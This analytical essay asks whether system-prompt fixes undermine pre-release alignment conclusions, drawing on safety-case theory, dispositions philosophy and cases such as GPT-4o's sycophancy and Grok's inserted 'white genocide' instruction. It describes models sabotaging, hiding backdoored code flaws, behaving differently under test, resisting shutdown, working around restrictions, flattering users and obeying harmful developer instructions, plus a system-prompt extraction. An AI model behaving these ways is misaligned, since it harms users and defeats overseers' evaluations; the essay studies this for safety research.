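# Whether prompt-level fixes undermine pre-release alignment conclusions

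## System prompts, alignment evaluations and safety cases

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or business customer places before a conversation with an AI model. Users usually do not see it, but it shapes every reply. An alignment evaluation is a test, normally run before release, of whether a model acts against the goals and limits its developer intended. When a model does well in its evaluation, misbehaves in use, and stops misbehaving after somebody edits its system prompt, people disagree about what the evaluation had established. The disagreement matters in practice because developers rely on these evaluations when they decide whether to release a model, and because editing a prompt is the quickest fix they have.

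### The model and the product around it

A large language model consists of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and after release they stay fixed until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. The model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next word or word fragment in a text. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a response *y* can therefore be written as P_θ(*y* | *s*, *x*), where θ is the weights, *s* is the system prompt and *x* is the rest of the conversation, including any documents and tool results. Changing *s* changes the probabilities without changing θ.

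Almost everyone uses a model inside a wrapper, which consists of the system prompt, the tools the model may call, its permissions, the filters that block some requests or replies, and the monitors that flag suspicious activity. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model but not much of the surrounding product, which also includes custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

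When a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, the wrapper includes a harness, which is the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and feeds back their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as two names for this software, and says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* instead reserves "harness" for the loop and puts the system prompt and tool descriptions under "scaffolding".

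A configuration is one model together with one particular wrapper, and the same weights can appear in several configurations. Anthropic sells a single set of Claude weights under two names. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable is open to general users and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted organizations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

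### Who writes the system prompt

A developer writes the system prompt for its own apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes a text that opens every conversation on the company's website and in its apps, supplies current information and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises this text from time to time, but the revisions do not reach customers who build on the model through its programming interface (the API). Those customers write their own instructions. An early version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a business that has the model act as a math tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student. Users sometimes contribute too, through settings that store their standing preferences.

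These instructions can conflict, so developers train models to rank them. Under what OpenAI calls the chain of command, some hard rules bind everyone, while customers and users can override a larger set of defaults. Because the model learns this ranking, a sentence in the system prompt works only as far as training has made the model follow such sentences. A permission check in the harness blocks an action whatever the model produces. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not fully match the Model Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and models may generalize from training in unintended ways.

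A developer can fix a problem faster in the system prompt than in the model's weights. The prompt is text that software inserts at the start of each conversation, so a developer can replace it in minutes and the new version applies from the next conversation. Changing the weights takes weeks, because the developer has to find a cause, prepare training data, train the model, and test it again in case the training has disturbed something else. The repair often waits for the next model. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that updates to the prompt on claude.ai had largely dealt with several safety issues, including some in child safety, and that it was still working on them in training for future releases. A commentator at O'Reilly who looked through a collected copy of Claude's system prompt remarked that "hotfixes abound"; a hotfix is a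 small, urgent software repair.

### What an alignment evaluation does

An alignment evaluation has to establish what a model will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what a model can do, as capability evaluations do. AISI tested three Anthropic models by giving each the role of a research assistant inside an AI company, assigning it safety research tasks that would affect the behavior and autonomy of future models, and counting how often it sabotaged the work. AISI found no sabotage, although two of the models frequently refused certain tasks. It also warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages only when confident of success.

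Developers now automate much of this work. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In each session, a second AI model, the investigator, uses a scenario to probe the model under test. It writes that model's system prompt, plays the user, and either invents the results of tool calls or connects the model to real tools on an isolated computer. It can also rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, including cooperation with misuse, deception of users and acting without a required human approval. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on which scenarios were included. The average score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

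Anthropic found that, in real work inside the company, the model worked around restrictions to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

The developer uses the evidence to write an alignment conclusion, a judgment about how likely the model is to act against its intended goals and limits. It appears in a system card, the technical document published with a model, or in a separate risk report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, repeats the company's belief that the model had no "significant coherent misaligned goals" and rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". By September the company had raised its rating to "low rather than very low" for Mythos 5.1, citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

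Pre-release alignment conclusions tend to be about a model's weights. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it reported a low level of misaligned behavior for Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model was the same. The inference is reasonable if the differences between the two wrappers have little effect on that behavior.

### Every test runs under some prompt

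An evaluator can use the product's system prompt, write another, or leave it empty, which is also a test condition and one that few customers reproduce. The choice can change results substantially. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on clearly harmful requests, first without a system prompt and then with a near-final version of the one for claude.ai. With identical weights, the share of harmless responses rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, a roughly elevenfold drop in failures. In longer conversations about child safety, the share of appropriate behavior rose from 84% to 100%. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects also rose slightly, from zero to 0.34%. These tests only measure how the model handles users who ask for something harmful, so a prompt's effect on harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative could be larger or smaller.

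The automated audit spreads its sessions over many prompts, all written or chosen by the investigator, but this does not guarantee that any session matches a given product. Outsiders cannot easily check, because Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, and keeps other versions private. API customers also run prompts that the developer may never have tried.

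An alignment audit can miss what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment, which is bad behavior that only a narrow range of inputs brings out in an otherwise safe model. The *Alignment Risk Update* describes a test in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to put flaws into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed the behavior, but monitoring of the model's actions caught it. Anthropic reasoned that a real model with this flaw would do no harm in its current internal use unless something there changed, such as the introduction of a new tool or scaffold. The company considers its audits weaker evidence about context-dependent misalignment than about consistent bad goals, and relies more on internal use and monitoring to cover it.

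Tests can differ from use in more than their prompts. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington research center, lists memory, tool access, an assigned role and signs of being tested among the things that may change a model's behavior. The last of these is now common. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Mythos 5.2 and points to the 43% of audit transcripts in which readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, that awareness pushed the behavior.

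### Safety cases, defeaters and defense in depth

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in other industries have long written them. A safety case connects an evaluation result to the conclusion that a product is safe to release, which the result alone does not establish. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) defines a safety case in terms of the delivered system operating in its intended context, which for an AI product means the whole configuration.

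*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several ways to argue that an AI system is safe. A developer may argue that the system cannot cause a given harm (inability), that it could but safeguards would stop it (control), or that it could but can be trusted not to (trustworthiness). An alignment conclusion mostly supports an argument from trustworthiness.

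A defeater is a reason to doubt a safety case. Following John Pollock, philosophers distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. Suppose an engineer claims that a passenger elevator's hoisting ropes can carry a full car, citing a test in which ropes held several times that load. If an inspector loads the installed car to its limit and a rope snaps, the result rebuts the claim. If the inspector instead learns that the engineer tested new ropes in a dry workshop, while the installed ones run through a damp shaft, the discovery undercuts the claim. The ropes may be sound, but the test is no longer a good reason to think so. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting such doubts, gives a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the claim as one example of a rationale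 for a defeater.

Elevators also have brakes that clamp onto the guide rails if the car descends too fast. This is defense in depth, the use of several safeguards so that harm requires more than one to fail. If the ropes fail once in a thousand years, and the brakes fail one in every thousand times they are needed, the car falls about once in a million years. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the failures are unrelated, and they might not be, since damp that rots the ropes might also seize the brakes.

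Layered arguments matter in a safety case as much as layered safeguards do in an AI system. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. They suggest that a claim supported by several diverse arguments might fare better. The worked AI safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) partly supports this. Many of its defeaters would defeat an inability argument used alone, but they weaken this case less because it relies heavily on control. The control argument also has defeaters, including an unresolved one, rated high, that an AI system may act faster than its overseers can respond.

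Anthropic uses a similar division in its risk assessment. It calculates the probability that a model causes harm in one of the ways the company considers by multiplying the probability that the model attempts a harmful action by the probability that an attempt succeeds. Alignment evidence is relevant to the first probability, and monitoring and security are relevant to the second. A system prompt doesn't fit neatly into this division because it is part of the wrapper, like a monitor, but works mainly by changing what the model attempts.

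### The question

Suppose a developer tests a model, concludes that it rarely misbehaves, and releases it. The model later misbehaves, and the developer stops it with a prompt-level fix, which changes the instructions but not the weights. One interpretation is that the tests only recorded how the model behaved under the prompts the testers happened to use, and never established the model's own dispositions, meaning what it tends to do under stated conditions whether or not those conditions arise. Another is that layered safety arguments are designed to handle failures that the developer can correct from outside the model, so the safety case for the deployed system can still hold.

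## What a working prompt fix shows in principle

Whether a failure during use overturns an alignment conclusion depends on what the developer concluded. Developers often state such conclusions in a sentence or two, and similar wording can express claims of very different strength.

### Three claims an alignment conclusion can make

Let X be some unwanted behavior, such as deleting a user's files without permission, and let p(*s*) be the share of tasks on which a model does X when its system prompt is *s*. The strongest conclusion, the model claim, is that p(*s*) is low for every reasonable prompt, meaning every prompt a developer or customer might write in good faith. The narrower configuration claim is that p(*s*₀) is low, where *s*₀ is the prompt in the configuration the developer tested. The harm claim is that the product rarely causes harm, whatever the model attempts.

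The model claim implies the configuration claim, as long as *s*₀ is a reasonable prompt, but the reverse does not hold. Neither claim determines whether the harm claim is true. A product's permissions may block enough attempts that a model which often attempts X does little damage, while a model that almost never attempts X may still be dangerous if one attempt is enough to cause the harm.

Anthropic's statements about Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organizations in April 2026, include more than one of these. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, quotes the company's conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", which is a model claim. The sentence quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* is a harm claim, because in it Anthropic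 rates "the risk of significantly harmful outcomes" from the model's misaligned actions. In the system card, as excerpted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic describes the model as its best-aligned so far and also the one that probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Mythos* that in many places Anthropic carefully reports aligned behavior without asserting that the model itself is aligned, which would make much of the card a set of configuration claims.

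An outsider cannot always tell which claim a developer is making. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they could not establish whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, memory, tools and guardrails. Until a developer specifies this, nobody can tell whether the claim covers a failure under a customer's prompt.

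The developer also has to decide in advance which prompts count as reasonable. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident while a misaligned one happens to cause none, and that almost any bad outcome can pass for "unintended" if people reconstruct the intention afterwards. Similarly, if the developer can rule a prompt unreasonable after the model has failed under it, no failure can ever count against the model claim.

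### What the failure defeats

Suppose the model does X in a product that runs under prompt *s*₁, and the developer stops the behavior by switching to prompt *s*₂.

If *s*₁ was a reasonable prompt, the failure counts directly against the model claim. A single failure does not refute "rarely", since it could be one in a million conversations. But if the developer can reproduce the failure on a substantial share of similar tasks, and such tasks are common, then p(*s*₁) is high, which falsifies the model claim because it covers every reasonable prompt.

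A failure in the product counts against the configuration claim only if the product was running the configuration that the developer tested. If a customer wrote a different prompt, the claim does not cover the failure, though people may ask why the developer thought so narrow a claim was enough for a release. If the configurations match, a high failure rate rebuts the claim and casts doubt on the test, whose tasks presumably did not resemble those that came up in use.

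Whether an incident counts against the harm claim depends on whether anyone was hurt and on what the claim assumed. If a permission check blocked the deletion, the incident doesn't rebut the claim, and it is one case of the check working. It may still show that one of the claim's assumptions was wrong. Suppose a developer assumed that the model attempts X on 0.1% of tasks and that safeguards miss 1% of attempts, which makes one harmful event in 100,000 tasks. If the model actually attempts X on 5% of tasks, the same safeguards allow one in 2,000.

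The fix is evidence that p(*s*₂) is low, which is compatible with all three claims. The fix does not make the model claim false. If the same failure had occurred and the developer had tried a dozen edits without success, the model claim would be just as false, and the outlook for the product would be worse. Anthropic's own revisions follow the same logic. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company raised its risk rating because of incidents.

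A working fix shows that a few words can move the model from a high rate of X to a low one. A reasonable objection is that if the behavior is that sensitive to wording, tests under *s*₀ were never good evidence about other prompts, so the fix does undercut the model claim. I think the objection is right about the sensitivity, but the doubt had already arisen when the model passed a test under one prompt and then failed under another. The fix helps explain that gap by showing that a change to the prompt can close it. This is evidence about the scope of the failure, because it helps identify which configurations are likely to share it.

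### What the fix is evidence of

A working prompt fix is weaker evidence about the cause of a behavior than it looks. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. Similarly, an added instruction can suppress a behavior that came from the training data, a confusing tool or an unusual task.

A developer can learn more by varying one thing at a time. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, explains why using a model that resists being shut down in a scenario designed to provoke this. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself. Or it may be easy to push into almost any behavior with a sufficiently contrived setup, in which case its resistance has nothing to do with self-preservation. The rate of resistance alone fits both explanations. Researchers can begin to separate them by holding the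 scenario fixed and varying only whether the model is under threat.

The same researchers warn about circular analysis. Someone who keeps adjusting a scenario until the model misbehaves ends up selecting a version whose measured rate of misbehavior is high partly by luck. Almost any further change will then seem to help, because the luck does not carry over, an effect known as regression to the mean. A developer who edits the prompt from the one conversation that went wrong and reruns it risks the same error. The remedy is to rerun the old prompt as many times as the new one and to include tasks other than the one that exposed the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues took a related precaution while adjusting their scenarios to elicit misbehavior. They checked each adjustment across randomly chosen versions of the scenario and randomly chosen models, to avoid tuning everything to a single case.

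### The masking reading

One interpretation of a prompt-level fix is that the model still has the tendency that caused the problem, and the new prompt only keeps it from showing. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades. The simplest account treats a disposition as a conditional, so that an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. For example, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

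The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) collects the standard counterexamples. One, from Mark Johnston in 1992 and Alexander Bird in 1998, is a fragile glass in protective packing. The glass will not break when struck, yet it seems as fragile as ever, because the packing has only interrupted the process that leads from a blow to a breakage. Johnston calls such an interfering factor a mask. Bird calls it an antidote, by analogy with a drug that stops a poison from killing while leaving it poisonous. In *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004), Bird draws the general lesson that an object can have a disposition even when the matching conditional is false.

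On the masking reading, the weights are like glass and the added instruction is like the packing around it. Further training would be more like annealing a new glass joint. David Lewis uses that example in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) to show that people can change a disposition itself, because the annealed joint is less fragile.

Lewis and many others hold that dispositions are intrinsic, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. This view applies rather well to models, because a developer can run many identical copies of the same weights. If a copy in an unpatched product still does X, then on this view the patched copy is also disposed to do X. If somebody deletes the sentence added to the prompt, every response returns to its original probability.

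Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reaches a similar position through Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and a merely continent one. Both do the right thing, but the continent person has to overcome a contrary inclination. Zare argues that behavior in a sample of conditions cannot show which disposition produced it. The same harmless answer could come from a stable grasp of why the harm matters, from a habit tied to the look of a test, or from deliberate deception. As a better test, Zare proposes disturbing a model's internal state for a sustained period, releasing it, and checking whether it recovers in situations that do not repeat the original prompt. The comparison has to include a control system that behaves equally well in evaluation for a different reason, such as a prompt asking it to, and a patched model is close to being such a control. If both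 systems recover in the same way, the test has not distinguished them.

Anthropic's practice is at least compatible with this reading. In June, it patched problems through the claude.ai prompt that it still meant to train away, including worse handling of some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company may have had other reasons for the training, such as protecting customers who write their own prompts, but those customers would need protection only if the tendency remained without the claude.ai prompt.

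### The correction reading

The other reading starts from the fact that a model always acts in some context. An empty system prompt is one more value of *s*, and it is hard to see why the model's behavior under an empty prompt should be more truly its own than its behavior when told to be careful. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen argue similarly about packed glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that the glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, rather than simply when struck. A shipper who knows that doesn't need to settle whether the glass is "really" fragile, and a developer deciding whether to keep a product running is in much the same position.

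The packing analogy also overlooks that foam protects any glass, whereas a written instruction works only if training has made the model responsive to it. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss a theory on which people have a straightforward disposition to follow a rule, which their other dispositions sometimes mask. They reject the theory because some of these interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and intrinsic to the person, and so cannot count as outside interference. A defender of the correction reading can likewise argue that a model's readiness to follow instructions is part of what the model is disposed to do. The parallel is imperfect because the instruction that triggers this readiness comes from outside the model and other people can remove it.

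More importantly, developers want this readiness. Nobody can foresee every situation, so a model should stop when a legitimate authority tells it to. A model that does X because no one had thought to forbid it, then stops when the developer forbids it, has behaved much better than one that carries on. Under OpenAI's chain of command, customers may also override many defaults, so a model whose behavior never changed with its instructions would violate its specification.

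Conditional dispositions can also be regular enough to measure. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) treat a propensity as a position *t* on a scale, for example from reckless to timid. Each task has a band from *l* to *u* within which a model is likely to succeed, and the probability of success is proportional to σ(*a*(*t* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *t*)), where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how sharp the edges of the band are. They used prompts to shift six model families in both directions and estimated how far *t* moved. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behavior on others. The traits were mild, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, and sabotage might be less regular. Still, the result suggests that a tendency measured under a stated prompt can generalize to new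 tasks, and a configuration claim depends on such generalization.

The best reply from the masking side is that an obedient model behaves only as well as its instructions. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to test how well assistants support users' control over their own lives, for instance by declining to make a major decision for them. In a later addition, they ran nine 2026 models on 600 of its items under four system prompts. One asked the model to support the user's autonomy, and another asked it to follow requests directly and skip caveats. All nine models scored highest under the autonomy prompt and lowest under the direct one, with gaps of 6.5 to 21.1 percentage points. The researchers note that the gain under the autonomy prompt partly reflects instruction-following and does not establish an independent disposition. The losses under the direct prompt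 presumably have the same source, so the instruction-following that lets a prompt correct a model also lets a careless customer make it worse.

The effect varied greatly by behavior. The average gap was 30.1 points for leaving important decisions to the user and only 2.8 for correcting misinformation. A successful fix for one behavior is therefore poor evidence that a similar sentence would fix another.

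Attempts to separate the model's effect from the prompt's give little support to either reading. In *HumanAgencyBench*, two Claude models held the top two places under all four prompts, at least 21.4 points ahead of the other models, so something about the Claude models persisted across prompts. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five models on value alignment under five personas, including a utilitarian and a corporate one, and attributed 79% of the variation in scores to the persona and 21% to the model. Those shares depend on the choice of personas, since almost all of the variation would have come from the models if the five prompts had been nearly identical.

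Correction also requires somebody to notice the failure in time. The reviewers of the DeepMind safety case cite the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty code sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes in 2012 and cost the firm over $460 million. A developer who can replace a prompt in minutes can prevent a repeat of such an accident but can't undo the damage already done.

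Defenders of the correction reading still have two good answers. The first is that training does not reliably remove a disposition either. Zare cites 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave models hidden triggers for bad behavior and found that the behavior could survive safety training, and that some of that training taught the models to hide it better. Comparing a prompt fix to packing a glass and training to annealing it may therefore overstate how well weight-level fixes work. The second answer is that the masking reading holds developers to a standard they cannot meet. Großmann reports a result by Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify a property over an unlimited range of inputs. If testing could never have established the strict form of the model claim, a prompt-level fix does not change that claim's status.

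I think this last answer is correct, but it is a reason for developers not to assert the strict model claim. They could assert a weaker one. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. Applied to models, this becomes a claim about the average of p(*s*) over some population of prompts, which a developer can estimate by sampling. The usual objection is that nobody knows how to weigh infinitely many possible cases against one another. Prompts can naturally be weighted by how often customers use them, although these weights change as the customers do. An average can still hide prompts on which the model always fails. If one prompt in a thousand is like this, a developer who draws a thousand prompts at random has about a 37% chance of finding none of them, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

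Separating the claims resolves much of the disagreement. The masking reading is right that a failure under a reasonable prompt refutes the strict model claim and that no edit to the prompt repairs that claim. The correction reading is right that the patched product may be safe enough. How reliably the model follows legitimate corrections while resisting bad instructions remains an empirical question. A developer who wants to rely on that ability has to test it separately, and one successful fix is a single observation in its favor.

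### Adding an instruction and removing one

How a fix bears on the model depends on whether the developer added words or took them away.

An additive fix adds an instruction to suppress something the model does by default, like the line OpenAI added to stop a model from bringing up goblins. The unwanted behavior appeared without anyone asking for it, which suggests that it comes from the weights or from an interaction between the weights and the task. The packed glass analogy fits this case well. The behavior can still appear in any configuration without the new line, including API customers' products. The added line can also overcorrect. In the terms of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, it may push the model past the opposite edge of the band, so that an assistant that used to delete files too freely now asks permission to save one.

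A subtractive fix removes an instruction that was causing the behavior, as when xAI deleted lines from the prompt of its chatbot Grok. This is more reassuring about the model's defaults. If the behavior stops when the developer removes the line and returns when the developer restores it, the line was a cause. Only configurations that contain a similar instruction are at risk.

The philosophical literature also has a counterpart to this, called a mimicker. In an example of Lewis's, a man who hates styrofoam tears apart a styrofoam dish whenever he hears somebody strike it. The dish breaks when struck, but on the usual view it is not fragile. A bad instruction does not excuse the model entirely in the same way, because the model itself does X, whereas the man does the tearing. A subtractive fix therefore still shows that the model obeyed a bad instruction.

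How much the bad behavior counts against the model depends on the deleted instruction. If the line was plainly an order to do something harmful, the model should have refused, and it will probably obey the next person who writes such a line. If the line was innocent, such as "do not give up until the task is done", and the model took it as permission to get around a security restriction, then the model misjudged what its instructions allowed. That is a fault in the model even though deleting the line stopped the behavior. If the line was a request for something within a customer's rights that the customer later regretted, the model did what it was supposed to do and the fault lies with whoever wrote the prompt. To tell these cases apart, a developer can paraphrase the deleted line, insert it into unrelated prompts, and try other instructions that are about as bad.

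Many real edits remove one sentence and add another, because people rewrite sentences. The developer can separate the effects by testing the prompt with only the old sentence, only the new one, both, and neither. If the model behaves well with neither sentence, the old one caused the misbehavior. If it still misbehaves, the new sentence is suppressing a default behavior.

### An invented example

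The company and numbers here are made up. A developer tests a coding assistant 1,000 times under its own system prompt and sees no unapproved deletions. If the true rate of deletions is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 runs, this gives about 0.3%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that, in that configuration, the assistant deletes files without approval on at most 0.3% of tasks like those in the test. The figure does not cover any other prompt. In a product with 100,000 such tasks a day, it would allow up to 300 unapproved deletions daily.

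A customer then builds a product with a different prompt, which asks the assistant to finish jobs without interrupting the user, and the assistant deletes a folder. The developer adds a sentence requiring approval for deletions, runs the patched configuration 200 times and sees no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate for this configuration is now about 1.5%, five times the original bound for the developer's own prompt. The original bound still stands, because the deletion happened under a different prompt. But if the developer had told customers that the assistant deletes files on fewer than 0.3% of tasks under any reasonable prompt, the retest cannot restore that claim. Another 800 clean runs would lower the patched configuration's bound to 0.3% but would not test the prompts other customers have written.

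The retest may not even show that the new sentence works. Suppose the assistant had been deleting files on 0.5% of the customer's tasks. A useless edit would then pass 200 runs without a failure about 37% of the time, because 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If the earlier rate had been 3%, a useless edit would pass only about 0.2% of the time, so 200 runs without a failure would be strong evidence that something had changed. The developer therefore needs to measure the failure rate under the old prompt before interpreting a clean result under the new one.

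All of these bounds assume independent runs. If the 1,000 original runs were 50 scenarios repeated 20 times each, and the assistant tends to do the same thing across repeats of a scenario, the test gives little more information than 50 independent runs. The upper bound is then closer to 6%.

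## Released models that developers corrected by editing a prompt

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and xAI each had to correct released models that behaved badly. Both companies edited the prompt first and later published explanations, which cover GPT-4o's flattery, a series of failures by the chatbot Grok, and a habit among OpenAI's models of mentioning goblins.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the new version praised almost anything, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick, which the model called genius and worth a $30,000 investment. The model also praised the clarity of a user who pretended to have paranoid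 delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which the company considered a possible danger to users' mental health.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's math, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced employees talked to the model, and a small number of ChatGPT users tried it in an A/B test, which compares ratings and usage between people who have different versions. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it. OpenAI launched the update even though some employees said the model felt slightly off.

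OpenAI's first repair was an edit to ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27. OpenAI did not publish the prompt, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to reveal it before and after the change. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison compared the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new prompt dropped these and included the instruction "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced the edit as a "first fix" and wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects "but found an antidote".

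Willison notes in an update that OpenAI later contradicted McLaughlin's diagnosis, confirming that the line about matching the user's vibe was not the cause, and that other observers reported the line had been in the prompt for much longer. On Monday OpenAI began a weight-level fix, replacing the updated model with the previous version over about 24 hours. It treated the prompt edit as a stopgap until the replacement was complete.

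OpenAI traced the flattery to training. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and some other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had written in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

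A successful fix can easily suggest the wrong cause. OpenAI's edit to the GPT-4o prompt removed one sentence and added another, so its success does not show which change mattered. If previous versions of GPT-4o ran with the old sentence and flattered people less, that sentence was not enough to produce the behavior, though it might still have made it worse in combination with the new weights. OpenAI wrote that it made the edit to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it published no rates of sycophancy before and after.

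This case is weak evidence for the complaint that testers use the wrong prompts. The people in the A/B test were using ChatGPT, presumably with its normal system prompt, so OpenAI had tested something close to the configuration it released. But it didn't measure the behavior that went wrong, and the ratings it did collect may have made that behavior look good, since people who enjoy flattery will give it a thumbs-up.

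Accounts also differ on what the checks found. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the company's Model Behavior team tried the new version before launch, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers reportedly approved it because its users came back more often. If the Times is right, a pre-release check caught the problem and OpenAI released the model anyway, so the episode is mainly evidence about how the company made release decisions.

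OpenAI revised its conclusion, calling the launch "the wrong call", and added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when the only evidence is the impression of expert testers. Before this, it had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination to track progress. The prompt edit played no part in the reasoning, and OpenAI would have had the same grounds for changing its process if the edit had done nothing.

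Replacing the weights did not fully fix the problem either, since the restored version was also sycophantic, according to the same report by The Decoder. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, told users after the rollback that system prompts were too blunt a tool for something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully, and that the company was relying more on training. One expert told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

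### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that users of the social network X can call on by tagging @grok in a post. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a claim about a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate. Grok replied, without mentioning baseball, that the genocide claim was highly debated and that South African courts and officials had called it imagined.

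xAI explained that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt, in violation of the company's policies (Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). The inserted instruction reportedly applied "even if the query is unrelated", according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. Grok also expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis had murdered, and xAI attributed this to the same modification. If that is correct, the change affected subjects far from the one it was about.

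The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI removed the change, restored the earlier prompt, and promised to publish its prompts and stop employees from changing them without review. No pre-release test could have covered the change, because an employee made it after release and without permission. The failure shows that Grok would follow a bad instruction from its developer, and that a single employee could give it one.

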